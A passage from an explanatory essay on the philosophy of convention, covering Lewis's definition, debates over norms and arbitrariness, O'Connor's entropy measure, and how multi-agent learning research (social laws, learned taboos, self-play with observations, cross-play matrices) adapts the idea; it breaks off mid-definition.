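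Sanctions can even create a second equilibrium. Guala gives a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is the dominant action. If guilt or reproach lowers the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 0, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both become coordination equilibria, so a habit of cooperating could be a convention. If an authority instead deducts 3 for every defection, even when both players defect, a defector gets 0 against a cooperator, where cooperating would earn 2, and −2 against another defector, where cooperating would earn 0. Cooperation is now dominant, so players cooperate, as they may under the first penalty, but this isn't a convention because there is no alternative equilibrium.

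### Are conventions norms in any case?

Some philosophers think that enforcement is part of what a convention is. If people conventionally stand a certain distance apart when they talk, it seems natural to say that they *should*, and that someone who stands too close has done something wrong. Lewis's definition mentions preferences and expectations but contains no "ought". According to the encyclopedia's entry on convention, Gilbert and the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor both concluded that Lewis's conditions are therefore not sufficient for a convention.

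Lewis anticipated the complaint. As Amadae and Guala present his account, "convention" is not a normative term, but conventions may still be "a species of norms". If Ada belongs to a population with a convention, she has reason to believe that conforming would satisfy her own preferences and most other people's, and that they reasonably expect it of her. Other things being equal, Lewis says, we presume that people ought to do what satisfies their own preferences and those of others, so Ada ought to conform. If she doesn't, people will see that she has acted against her own preferences and theirs, and will tend to punish, blame or distrust her.

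Gilbert replies that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms. Rational agents could have a Lewisian convention without enforcing it or thinking that anyone ought to follow it. She imagines a community whose members usually take tea at four but don't consider it mandatory. When Sally invites Charles for five, he is a little surprised but sees nothing improper in it. Gilbert suggests we wouldn't call this a convention, while Guala doubts that ordinary usage settles the matter.

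The tea drinkers may not be a good test of Lewis's view, because we aren't told whether any of them wants to take tea when the others do. If nobody cares, Lewis's definition excludes the habit too. Gilbert is right that a tendency to become a norm is not the same as being one. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because Lewis never included normativity in his definition and so doesn't need to show that every convention is normative.

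Marmor's position is also closer to Lewis's than this grouping suggests. Marmor (1996), in *On convention*, says Lewis gives a good but limited answer to why people should follow conventions, and finds Gilbert's account more seriously flawed. Gilbert traces the "ought" to a joint commitment that no member of the group can cancel alone, and uses this to explain why people feel they must excuse a breach. Marmor objects that this doesn't distinguish conventions from many other rules that people follow. Valković (2018), in *Normativity in Lewis' and Bicchieri's Accounts of Conventions and Norms*, also sides with Lewis, arguing that the normative force of conventions comes from practical rationality and independent moral norms, and that it is unclear what other kind of normative force there could be.

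In an experiment by Guala, groups of three people chose between red and blue for nine rounds, and each person earned 10 tokens whenever all three chose the same colour. Most groups soon settled on one colour. Before the tenth round, the experimenters told only one player that the payoffs had changed. If that player kept to the group's colour, all three would get 200 tokens. If the player switched, he or she would get 300 and the others nothing. Only 29% switched. In a separate version with no earlier rounds, the third player saw the other two choose red and then faced the same decision, and 68% switched.

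Guala concludes that playing together creates a pressure to conform that goes beyond self-interest and general norms of fairness. The large gap between 29% and 68% is hard to explain by fairness alone, since the tokens at stake were the same. It could still reflect goodwill towards two people who had just helped the player earn money, rather than respect for the convention itself, and Guala leaves the mechanism open. Whatever the mechanism, the pressure favoured the colour a group had already settled on, so it worked like the penalty for driving on the minority side and did not make either colour the only possible solution.

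People also follow arbitrary rules when there is nobody to coordinate with. In the baseline experiments of *Why people follow rules* (2025), 55–70% of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule even though they were alone and anonymous, obeying left them worse off, and breaking the rule hurt no one. Across four series of experiments with 14,034 participants, unconditional rule-following and social expectations explained most of the conformity. So a rule can be arbitrary without being a convention in Lewis's sense, since a person acting alone has no coordination problem to solve. Unconditional respect for a rule also has the same effect as the fine of 1.5. Drivers who kept right only out of such respect would do so whatever others did, and if all drivers were like that, keeping right would not be a convention. In practice, though, few people would keep obeying the law if they faced a stream of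 oncoming traffic.

### Rules that define a game

In 1969 the philosopher John Searle distinguished two kinds of rule. *Regulative* rules govern an activity that could go on without them. Traffic law is an example, since someone on the wrong side of the road is still driving. *Constitutive* rules create the activity, so someone who slides a bishop along a row is no longer playing chess. These rules typically make one thing count as another in a certain context, as trapping the opponent's king counts as winning in chess.

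Until the late fifteenth century, the queen in European chess moved only one square at a time, along a diagonal. People played by that rule for centuries, so the modern rule has an alternative when Ada and Ben are choosing which game to play. It has none once they have started a game of modern chess and Ada is choosing a move.

Choosing which game to play can itself be a coordination problem. Suppose Ada and Ben each come to the board with one version of the queen in mind. Each gets 1 if the versions match and 0 otherwise, the same payoffs as in the example of the two drivers. A settled habit of playing with the modern queen can therefore be a convention about which game to play, even though the rules are compulsory within the game.

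The rules of a game may leave players many choices or none. If a king in chess is in check and has only one legal escape, every competent player will make the same move. In Hanabi, a hint names a colour or rank, and any further meaning partners give it can be a convention within the game. Starting with ten hint tokens instead of eight would change the rules of the game.

Marmor thinks that Lewis's theory covers coordination conventions but that constitutive conventions need a separate theory. Constitutive conventions make up "autonomous practices", whose point and values come from the practice itself. Drivers already want to avoid a collision before anyone has chosen a side of the road, so their convention solves a problem that existed without it. Chess can't be described as the solution to an earlier problem in the same way, because nobody wanted to checkmate an opponent before there was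 chess.

This seems right about what makes such practices worthwhile. But people who already know chess still have to play by the same rules as their opponents, which is a coordination problem. Lewis's theory can explain why they stick to one set of rules, even if it can't explain why they care about the game.

A similar ambiguity affects the social contract, the idea that people owe obedience to government because they have, in effect, accepted it in place of a lawless "state of nature". Amadae reports that Lewis did not count Thomas Hobbes's version as a convention, because the only alternative Hobbes offers to civil society is a state of nature too bad to be a real alternative. Lewis did accept a version based on Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or hares separately, and hunting hares is at least tolerable. Amadae responds that most societies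 could have lived under various constitutions. A society may therefore have workable alternatives to its particular government even if it has none to government itself.

For trained agents, the simulator usually sets the rules. If it allows only legal moves, the agent cannot break the rules, although the programmer could have written different ones. Anyone who claims that rules enforce an agent's behaviour therefore has to specify which game they mean and who could have changed it.

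### Laws built in by a designer

Designers of artificial agents can build a rule into the agents instead of relying on persuasion or punishment. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) was written with a plan in mind to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by different members of the department. No single programmer could reasonably control them all, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed *social laws*, restrictions that every programmer accepts and can count on the others to accept. Their first example is a law that each robot keep to the right of the path, which prevents head-on collisions without negotiation.

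They then worked out traffic laws for robots on an *n* by *n* grid, where two robots collide if they occupy the same square. Their first law, for robots that can't sense each other, requires all of them to keep moving along a single winding loop that passes through every square once. Since each robot advances one square at a time, the gaps between them never change and they never collide. A robot reaches any destination within a number of steps proportional to *n*². On a ten by ten grid, however, it might need 99 steps to reach the square just behind it.

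The second law is for robots that can detect others one square away. It adds a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original. Robots go right along odd rows and left along even ones, down odd columns and up even ones. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. Further rules govern the blocks between the streets. This law still prevents collisions but lets each programmer plan routes close to the shortest.

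Parts of these laws are arbitrary. If every robot went round the loop in the opposite direction, the gaps would still never change, so a mirror image of the one-way system would work just as well. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, propose choosing the useful law that restricts agents least, which assumes that designers have several to choose from. Designers can't use this criterion to choose between a traffic law and its mirror image, though, because both restrict the robots equally.

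The designer has an alternative, then, but a robot that can only obey does not. Whether its obedience resembles a convention depends on what it would do if it could choose. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, notes that the earlier theory simply assumed obedience, and that agents with different designers might have good reason to break some laws. He calls a law stable only if no forbidden action would guarantee an agent more than the permitted ones do, as long as the other agent obeys. (He mostly assumes cautious agents, which judge each action by its worst possible result.)

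In the original driving game, "keep right" and "keep left" both pass this test. But a law telling the two prisoners to stay silent fails, because each would do better by confessing while the other obeyed. Two robots built to stay silent would still do so, and would do much better than two that confessed. Their silence would be uniform and would benefit both, but it would not be a convention because it is not an equilibrium.

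Tennenholtz uses "convention" differently from Lewis, to mean a social law that permits exactly one joint action, whether or not another would have worked. A law requiring the original caller to call the hotel guest back would therefore be a convention for Tennenholtz but not for Lewis. Conversely, Lewis allows conventions to leave some choices open. For example, a convention about where to meet needn't specify whether people walk or ride there.

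### Arbitrary taboos among learning agents

Agents can also learn to enforce a rule on each other. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which foraged for berries in each 1,000-step episode. A berry was worth 4 points. One of the 24 berry types was poisonous. An agent that ate it got only 1 point for each further berry, starting 100 steps later. This delay made it hard for the agents to learn which type was poisonous.

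Any agent could fire a punishing beam at another, and normally the one firing lost 20 points and the target lost 35. The first condition had no taboos. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo and marked the eater with a colour that only other agents could see. Anyone who punished a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third added what the researchers call a "silly rule", an identical taboo on a harmless berry. Each punishment of a marked agent still lowered the group's total by 20 points, so the extra taboo seemed only to hurt the group's score.

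Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo on the poisonous berry they did, and the group eventually earned more despite the punishments. Groups that also had the silly rule did best of all for part of the training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, these groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth than groups with only the useful taboo, although the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Their explanation is that punishing is a general skill, which agents can practise on any offender, whereas complying means learning which particular berries to avoid. The second taboo gave the agents more practice at punishing, and reliable punishment then taught them to avoid the poison sooner.

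Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later, a correlation of −0.79. With the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which could be chance in a sample of 15. The researchers also placed trained agents alone in an empty room with a single berry and switched off their learning. Agents trained under the silly rule still avoided the harmless taboo berry, although nobody was there to punish them. This test shows what the agents learned to do, but it does not by itself show that punishment taught them to do it.

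The agents that avoided the harmless berry were not following a convention in Lewis's sense, because the game's payoffs enforced the taboo, much as the fine of 1.5 enforces driving on the right. If we ignore the time involved and the other berries on offer, eating the berry for 4 points loses points on average once the chance of losing 35 exceeds about 11%. That chance depends on whether others punish, not on whether they avoid the berry themselves. Punishing a marked agent earned 15 points whether or not anyone else punished offenders. The choice of berry was still arbitrary, because the experimenters could presumably have used any of the other 22 harmless berries with much the same result.

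For the taboo to be the agents' own convention, they would have to settle among themselves what to punish. Köster and colleagues did not model this, since their program marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. They cite Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd's suggestion that a slight tendency to punish what others punish could supply the reward, if people also punish those who fail to punish. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues had already explored the idea with learning agents. If agents were rewarded for punishing an act only when others punished it too, a population could sustain a taboo on any harmless berry it happened to settle on. Each agent would then have a strong incentive to comply, and the population could still have settled on a different taboo.

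## Is arbitrariness all or nothing?

For about a decade, the telephone system in Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, cut off every local call after three minutes. Residents came to expect that the original caller would ring back. Lewis notes that they could have managed almost as well if the person called had rung back, or the older of the two, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet. These rules would have been slightly less convenient, because the original caller might still remember the number. Lewis still counted the practice as a convention, as long as each person would go along with an alternative if the others did.

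In some cases, the alternative is far worse than what people actually do, or so unlikely to arise that nobody has thought of it. Philosophers disagree about whether the regularity is then still arbitrary, or arbitrary to a lesser degree.

### Stag or hare

The philosopher Seumas Miller used Rousseau's stag hunt to argue that a convention may have no alternative in Lewis's sense. The encyclopedia's entry on convention gives these payoffs for two hunters:

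| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Ada hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ada and Ben always hunt stag, each because they trust the other to stay, this looks like a convention but doesn't meet Lewis's definition. Lewis requires a convention to have a conventional alternative, and the obvious one here is for both to hunt hares. Under his condition 5, this qualifies only if Ada, when hunting hares, prefers Ben to hunt them too, but her payoff is 1 whatever he does. Miller thinks stag hunting is clearly a convention, and concludes that Lewis was wrong to require a conventional alternative.

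Earlier in his book, Lewis called hare hunting a convention, using his first, rough definition, which requires a proper coordination equilibrium. Hare hunting is one because Ada would get nothing by hunting stag alone and would be no better off if Ben hunted stag alone. The later definition requires her to prefer that Ben hunt hares too. She is indifferent, so hare hunting doesn't qualify.

A very small change in payoffs would make stag hunting a convention again. If hare hunters enjoyed company and got 1.1 each when both hunted hares, Ada would want Ben to join her in hunting hares. Yet her reason for staying with the stag hunt would be the same as before. This suggests that condition 5 is too demanding, but Miller's conclusion goes further than the example supports. If the definition required only a second equilibrium in which anyone who deviated alone would lose, hare hunting would qualify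 and stag hunting would count as a convention, but the hotel guest who can't dial out would still have no alternative.

### The only language in the world

Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that a practice can be a convention even if nobody who follows it knows of an alternative. He imagines an isolated society with one language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. Burge thinks they still speak it by convention. He agrees with Lewis that a convention needs an alternative, but places the arbitrariness in the "logic of the situation" rather than in people's minds. For Burge, a practice is arbitrary if it arose by historical accident rather than by a biological, psychological or sociological law, and if people could, with about the same effort, have learned an incompatible practice that served roughly the same purpose.

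In 1976 Lewis answered a related objection from the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who doubted that people know what they would want in imaginary situations and suggested that some societies have never considered alternatives to their customs. Lewis replied that condition 5 concerns people's present preferences about a possible situation, which can differ from what they would want in it. Odysseus, for example, wanted to be tied to the mast if he was going to hear the Sirens, though he knew that he would want to be free once he heard them. Lewis added that people can have a preference without having thought about it. He supposed that Jamieson would prefer a cold beer to a poke in the eye with a burnt stick, though he had probably never thought about the choice.

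This reply works for people who have never thought about other languages, because most of them would presumably want to speak as their neighbours did, whatever the language. It works less well for Burge's believers. Each of them may have the preference Lewis requires, but he also requires everyone to know that a workable alternative exists, and they all believe that none does. Burge seems right that their language is conventional anyway. An outsider could establish that by finding out whether another language would have served them, without asking what they believe.

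### Better, steadier or more likely

Lewis allowed for degrees of convention, on pages 76 to 80 of his book, but they measure how fully a population meets his conditions. If 95% of drivers keep right and expect others to, keeping right is nearly a perfect convention. Even if keeping right were much better than keeping left, it would be just as conventional by this standard, as long as drivers would still keep left if the others did.

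Gilbert objected to this kind of result. Suppose two drivers get 1 each if both keep left and 100 each if both keep right. Both outcomes are coordination equilibria, but if everyone keeps right, the natural explanation is that the payoff is a hundred times as large. In *Measuring Conventionality* (2021), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor reports Lewis's answer that people could never come to expect each other to follow an alternative that is bad enough. She finds this unconvincing because the better payoff could be any number from 1 to 100. It seems arbitrary to pick one number at which keeping right stops being a convention, and more sensible to say that keeping right becomes gradually less arbitrary as its payoff rises.

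Simons and Zollman (2019), in *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*, keep Lewis's definition but call some conventions more "natural" than others. A convention is more natural if it has a higher payoff, is harder to dislodge, or is more likely to emerge. These properties often go together. If keeping right has a payoff of 9 and keeping left has a payoff of 1, then in the replicator model a population that keeps left will abandon it once more than 10% of drivers switch to the right, while a population that keeps right will return to it even after nearly 90% switch to the left. But a convention can also have one of these properties without the others. Gasparri (2023), in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, points out that meeting at Grand Central Station at noon is more likely to emerge than meeting at any other place and time in New York, because people think of it first, but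 it is no better or more stable.

Simons and Zollman's main example is the indirect request. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but a listener who has never met the idiom could work out what the speaker wants, which makes the practice natural. The practice is also partly conventional, because nobody says "Do you have the capacity to pass me the salt?", even though it would support the same inference. Philosophers used to argue over whether such requests work by convention or by inference. If conventions can be more or less natural, the requests can work by both.

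### O'Connor's measure

O'Connor concentrates on how likely each solution is to emerge, since she thinks this best captures whether things could really have been otherwise. She borrows a quantity called entropy from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. Suppose a process can end in several ways, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with probabilities P(*x*₁), P(*x*₂) and so on. The information gained from seeing it end in *xᵢ* is

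I(*xᵢ*) = −log₂ P(*xᵢ*)

which is 0 for a certain outcome and grows without limit as the outcome becomes less likely. The entropy is the average of this over all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

H = Σ P(*xᵢ*) × I(*xᵢ*)

Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the amount of information in one toss of a fair coin. If drivers end up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, each outcome carries −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If they end up on the right 90% of the time, the right carries 0.152 bits and the left 3.322, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If they always end up on the right, the entropy is 0.

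The entropy describes the problem as a whole. O'Connor measures how natural a particular solution is by that solution's information value, which is closer to 0 for more natural solutions.

One way to find the probabilities is to use *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting points that lead to each outcome. In the replicator model, with payoffs of 9 on the right and 1 on the left, a population ends up driving on the left only if more than 90% of drivers start there. If every starting mixture is equally likely, the left has a 10% chance, which gives the 0.47 bits just calculated. The entropy is 1 bit with equal payoffs and 0.08 bits with a payoff of 100 on the right. It keeps falling as the payoff on the right rises but never reaches 0.

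More options raise the entropy, which has no upper limit. Four equally likely meeting places give 2 bits. O'Connor would expect the choice of the word "fork" to be far more arbitrary than the choice of a side of the road, though she doubts that anyone could usefully list all the alternative words. Only a practice with an entropy of 0 is not conventional at all, so she concludes that almost everything people do together is at least slightly conventional.

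### What repeated training could measure

The probabilities can also come from simulations. O'Connor imagines ten people playing a game whose two equilibria have payoffs of 1 and 10. The worse equilibrium emerges in 6% of 10,000 simulated runs, which gives an entropy of 0.33 bits. In the replicator model of the same game, the worse equilibrium has a 9% chance of emerging, and the entropy is 0.44 bits.

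A researcher could do the same with learning agents by training them many times from different random seeds, sorting the runs by the solution they reached, and using each solution's share of the runs as its probability. The number of runs matters because a small sample can miss a solution. If one solution turns up in a tenth of all runs, ten runs will miss it 35% of the time, and the estimate will then be 0 bits instead of 0.47.

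The result depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. For example, the two Q-learners from the driving game move each estimate halfway towards the latest reward. If they get a reward of 9 for matching on the right and 1 for matching on the left, and every estimate starts at 0, they stay on whichever side they first match on. Half the runs end on the left, so the entropy is 1 bit, the same as if the two sides were equally good.

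If the road and the rewards stay the same but every estimate starts at 10, early rewards fall short of the estimates. The learners therefore soon try the other side and find that the right gives a higher reward. They settle on the left only if they mismatch eight times in a row at the start, which lowers both of their estimates to 0.625, and then first match on the left. This happens in one run out of 32, so the entropy is 0.20 bits.

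O'Connor accepts that her measure depends on how a researcher represents the problem. In her example, two friends choose each week between watching *Moonstruck* and *Raising Arizona*. If each film has an even chance, the entropy is 1 bit. If there is also a 2% chance that they just talk instead, with the rest split evenly between the films, the entropy rises to 1.12 bits. She advises picking the representation that suits the question. Someone studying the effect of payoffs alone might use a simple model, while someone studying a particular society should include its history. For example, a country with many immigrants from places where people drive on the right is unlikely to start from an even mixture of left- and right-side driving.

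This is reasonable advice for explaining how a practice arose, but it means that the measure can conflict with Lewis's definition. If a program gives every driver a slight initial bias toward the right, and every run ends with drivers on the right, the entropy is 0. Yet two drivers who began on the left would do just as well and have no reason to switch. The bias makes no difference under Lewis's definition, which depends on whether an alternative could sustain itself. Low entropy may therefore mean that the task has only one good solution or that the learners share a bias.

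Gasparri distinguishes how likely a behaviour is to become a convention from features of the behaviour itself, such as how well it pays, how stable it is and how well it fits people's existing dispositions. These features can make a behaviour likely to become a convention, but that likelihood can't produce them. For instance, speakers usually prefer short words for common things, but if a language has used up its short words, a common new gadget will probably get a long one, even though a long word isn't particularly good for the purpose. Gasparri also notes that a population may try an obvious but poor solution first and soon give it up. Counting solutions too early in training would record the abandoned one.

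### Colour words

Languages divide up colours differently. Some use one word for both green and blue, while others treat light green and dark green as separate colours. Universalists think every language bases its colour categories on six colours that stand out to the human eye (red, green, yellow, blue, white and black). Relativists think the divisions mostly depend on what people need to communicate. Both accept that perception limits the possible divisions but leaves more than one open, so O'Connor sees this as a dispute about degree.

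She applies her measure to the number of basic colour terms in a language, the part that is easiest to count. In Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's survey of 98 languages, this number ranges from two to eleven. The entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if all ten numbers were equally common, and 0 if perception fixed the same number for every language. The actual entropy is 3.01 bits, about what it would be for eight equally common numbers.

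O'Connor doesn't claim that this figure proves the relativists right, though it seems to favour them. It doesn't measure where the boundaries between colours fall, and universalists can explain the varying number of terms by saying that colour vocabularies develop in stages. Languages also influence one another, so the 98 languages are not independent attempts at the same problem.

Word order seems more constrained. A language can arrange subject, verb and object in six ways, so the entropy could be as high as 2.59 bits. Across 402 languages it is 1.57 bits, roughly equivalent to three equally likely orders, because 87% of them put the subject first. Some of this preference may be due to shared history, but one theory is that the common orders reduce errors by spreading information more evenly through the sentence.

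### Copying what others did

In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, Ruth Millikan describes conventions as patterns that people reproduce and that spread partly through the weight of precedent, not because they work better. Her account doesn't depend on how good or how likely the alternatives are. It also doesn't require people to reason about each other, or the pattern to be regular. Saying "gesundheit" when someone sneezes is a convention because children copy it only because other people say it. Slicing bread with a knife isn't one, even if children learn it from their parents, because they are copying something that works better than using a fork.

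This easily covers Burge's society, since its children learn the language from their elders regardless of what they believe about other languages. It also includes customs that solve no coordination problem, such as how people respond to a sneeze, where nothing goes wrong if two people respond differently. That makes the category rather broad for studying how people coordinate.

Millikan's test is harder to apply when usefulness depends on precedent. Drivers keep right because it is useful, but it is useful only because other drivers already do it. The word "partly" allows for such cases but does not settle how much precedent is enough. O'Connor raises another problem. Millikan elsewhere defines a convention as something unlikely to emerge a second time, but a society that started again would have about an even chance of choosing the same side of the road.

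### Conventions with oneself

In *Convention for One* (2026), O'Connor argues that a single person can have conventions too. Kate often wakes at night and has to take a pill well before breakfast, but by morning she can't remember whether she took it. She starts turning the bottle upside down after taking the pill. This is the small signalling game with earlier Kate as the sender and later Kate as the receiver. The opposite code, with an upright bottle meaning that she had taken the pill, would have worked equally well.

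Marmor had denied in 1996 that such cases were possible. He thought that coordination problems arise because people don't know what others are doing, and that people are not ignorant of their own past behaviour. Lewis had briefly considered treating one person at different times as a population, but according to O'Connor he seems not to have regarded this as a literal convention.

Kate is a good counterexample to Marmor because she doesn't know what she did three hours earlier. O'Connor grants that Kate could have remembered, but replies that groups often have other ways to manage too. Pedestrians can dodge each other on the pavement without a rule about which side to walk on, but a rule saves them effort, as the bottle does for Kate.

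Marmor's argument has more force against some of O'Connor's other examples. Ryan visits his chickens every day in winter and always uses the front door of the coop, because his earlier trips have trampled the snow there. Banin tries the programming language Python before NetLogo and sticks with it because learning another would take time. In each case the first choice was arbitrary, but after that the man is taking the easier option. He knows what he did before and doesn't have to guess what anyone, including himself, will do.

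O'Connor anticipates the worry that every habit, and every skill that could have been learned differently, will now count as a convention. She replies that convention is a vague category, with clear cases and borderline ones, and that some personal conventions are probably borderline. She concedes that she cannot decisively answer someone who insists that conventions exist only in groups.

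## How did researchers on learning agents adapt Lewis's definition?

In the 1990s, several computer scientists drew on Lewis's definition to help robots and programs coordinate even when no designer could plan every encounter. They kept his idea that a convention is one of several workable solutions, but many dropped his conditions about what people expect, prefer and know.

### Ties between joint actions

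Boutilier's *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (1996) studies agents that all receive the same reward, such as a team of robots working for one owner. The same combinations of actions are therefore best for every agent, but several combinations may be tied for best. In the main example, two agents each move left or right, with the same payoffs as in Ada and Ben's driving game.

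A designer can break ties in advance by giving every agent the same ranked list of joint actions. When several joint actions are equally good, each agent does its part of the highest-ranked one. If "both left" is above "both right", Ada and Ben go left without communicating. Boutilier's companion paper, *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), discusses such imposed conventions, or social laws, alongside learned ones. The list only breaks ties, so a worse equilibrium never counts as an alternative. Lewis, by contrast, allowed people to have a convention of meeting at the better of two places.

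Without a list, the agents can learn from each other's past play. Each counts how often its partner has gone left or right, treats the proportions as probabilities and picks the best response. Suppose Ada and Ben each start with a count of one for each side, and so choose at random. If both go left, each expects the other to go left with probability 2/3 and goes left again, which strengthens the expectation. But if Ada goes left and Ben goes right, she expects him to go right next time and he expects her to go left. Both switch sides, so they fail to match again. Their counts are then level, and they go back to choosing at random. They get an even chance of matching every second round, and the probability that they still haven't matched after ten rounds is 1 in 32.

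Unlike the Q-learners, Boutilier's agents predict what their partner will do, as Lewis's condition 2 requires.

Boutilier also wanted a convention to be a fixed way of acting that needs no further deliberation. In a harder version of the game, an agent that tries to go left ends up on the right one time in ten, and the agents see only where they both ended up. A run of such accidents could upset a settled habit, and the agents would have to keep recalculating what to do.

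The proposed solution is for agents to rule out joint actions using only public evidence. Suppose both end up on the left. The chance of this was 81% if both were aiming left and 1% if both were aiming right. Each agent can work this out and knows that the other can too, so both go left from then on, even if both had been aiming right. If they end up on different sides, the evidence favours neither joint action and they keep trying.

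Boutilier requires common knowledge because an agent that also relied on private information, such as where it had been aiming, might settle on a different convention from its partner and never reconsider. The public outcome works like Lewis's "basis", because both agents see it, each can tell that the other sees it, and it leads them to the same conclusion.

### Conventions in simulated societies

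Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, studied larger populations whose members meet in pairs, for cases where designers can't agree on social laws beforehand. In their simulations, two agents who meet each score 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Each agent adopts the strategy with the highest total score in its memory. Suppose Ada has been keeping right and has met two drivers on the right and five on the left. Her total for the right is −3, and her total for the left, which she hasn't tried, is 0, so she switches to the left. She doesn't need to know the rules of the game or think about other drivers. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, in a class of games, this rule eventually leads everyone to a convention that it is rational to accept.

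Shoham and Tennenholtz count any law that restricts agents to a single strategy as a convention, even if it is not an equilibrium, as does Tennenholtz's later work on stable laws. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "always cooperate" is a rational convention in this sense because it raises the payoff an agent can guarantee itself. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that a central authority guarantees compliance, whereas Lewis's conventions are self-sustaining.

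Walker and Wooldridge (1995), in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 agents that searched a grid for food and could attack each other for it. Each agent started with one of four rules, chosen at random, about who had precedence, such as the agent on the right or the agent above. It observed which rules others used and could change its own. Walker and Wooldridge compared sixteen methods for deciding when to change. With the simplest, an agent switched to whichever rule it had seen most often, and after about 300 interactions an average of 75% of agents used the most popular rule. The average rose to 99% when agents that had seen one rule clearly ahead also shared their records of it with others nearby. It was only 73% when agents waited for a fourfold majority before switching.

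Walker and Wooldridge worried that following the majority was more like imitation than a reasoned choice. When all the rules are equally good, both lead to the same action, because copying the majority is also the best response to it. They can differ when some rules are better than others. Suppose that matching on the right is worth 9, matching on the left is worth 1, failing to match is worth 0, and 60% of drivers keep left. An imitator keeps left and averages 0.6, while a driver who considers the payoffs keeps right and averages 3.6.

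Some later work uses an even weaker definition. Zschache (2017), who simulated a simple form of reinforcement learning, counts a convention as established once all the actors' decisions "synchronise over time". The coordination game provides the alternatives that Lewis requires, but the definition keeps only one of his other conditions, general conformity.

### One equilibrium among several

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019; preprint 2018) cites Lewis and describes a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. Two conventions are incompatible if play is not in equilibrium when one player follows the first and everyone else follows the second. For example, a self-driving car trained with copies of itself may avoid every collision in simulation but drive on the wrong side of the road in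 the society it joins. The paper aims to prevent this kind of failure.

Learning to drive purely by imitation takes a lot of data. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead assume that the group has already settled on an equilibrium, so that a newcomer needs only enough data to find out which one. They train a whole simulated group, adding a few observations of the real group to ordinary self-play. In effect, each simulated agent tries to maximise

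expected reward + λ × Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

The sum runs over the observations, each of which pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that a member of the real group took in it. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action, and λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much the observations count. If the policy gives an observed action a probability of 0.9, the total falls by 0.1, but if the probability is 0.01, it falls by 4.6. The agent learns to drive from the rewards, and the observations make it more likely to settle on the group's side of the road.

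The added term can create equilibria that the original game doesn't have. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each scores a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B. If the data force one agent to choose A, the other four choosing B also becomes an equilibrium. Gradually reducing λ to zero avoids this, although Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a fixed λ caused no apparent problems.

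They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, ten agents drove around a grid, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for the new method to learn the group's convention. Imitating the same twenty observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

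The second task was a larger signalling game. A speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send any of 20 symbols to a listener, which had to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and agents from separate runs could not understand each other. Imitation alone worked for the speaker, which had only three cases to learn. It failed badly for the listener, which also had to learn how to move, even with hundreds of observations. Combining self-play with a fairly small number of observations gave high scores.

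The third task was a stag hunt on an 8 × 8 grid. An agent earned 1 point for stepping on a plant, and each agent earned 5 if they stepped on the stag together. Ordinary self-play almost never led to joint hunting, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the rewards to train partners that hunted. They made plants worth nothing and gave 0.1 points for reaching the stag alone. After observing these partners a moderate number of times, agents trained with the original rewards often learned to hunt too, which showed that joint hunting was stable.

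Lerer and Peysakhovich count both hunting and foraging as conventions. Their definition requires only that a second equilibrium exist, so it avoids Miller's objection to Lewis's condition 5.

### Finding conventions in a matrix of scores

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) define a convention, without mentioning equilibria, as a set of policies that work well together. They find these sets by pairing every policy in a population with every other and recording the scores in a "cross-play" matrix.

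Suppose four policies play ten rounds of the driving game. R1 always keeps right, and R2 does the same except in the first round. L1 always keeps left, and L2 does the same except in the first round. Their scores are:

| | R1 | R2 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| **R2** | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **L1** | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| **L2** | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

A version of the paper for a workshop in May 2026 gave exact conditions. Write J(π, π′) for the score of policies π and π′ together. If they belong to the same convention, then

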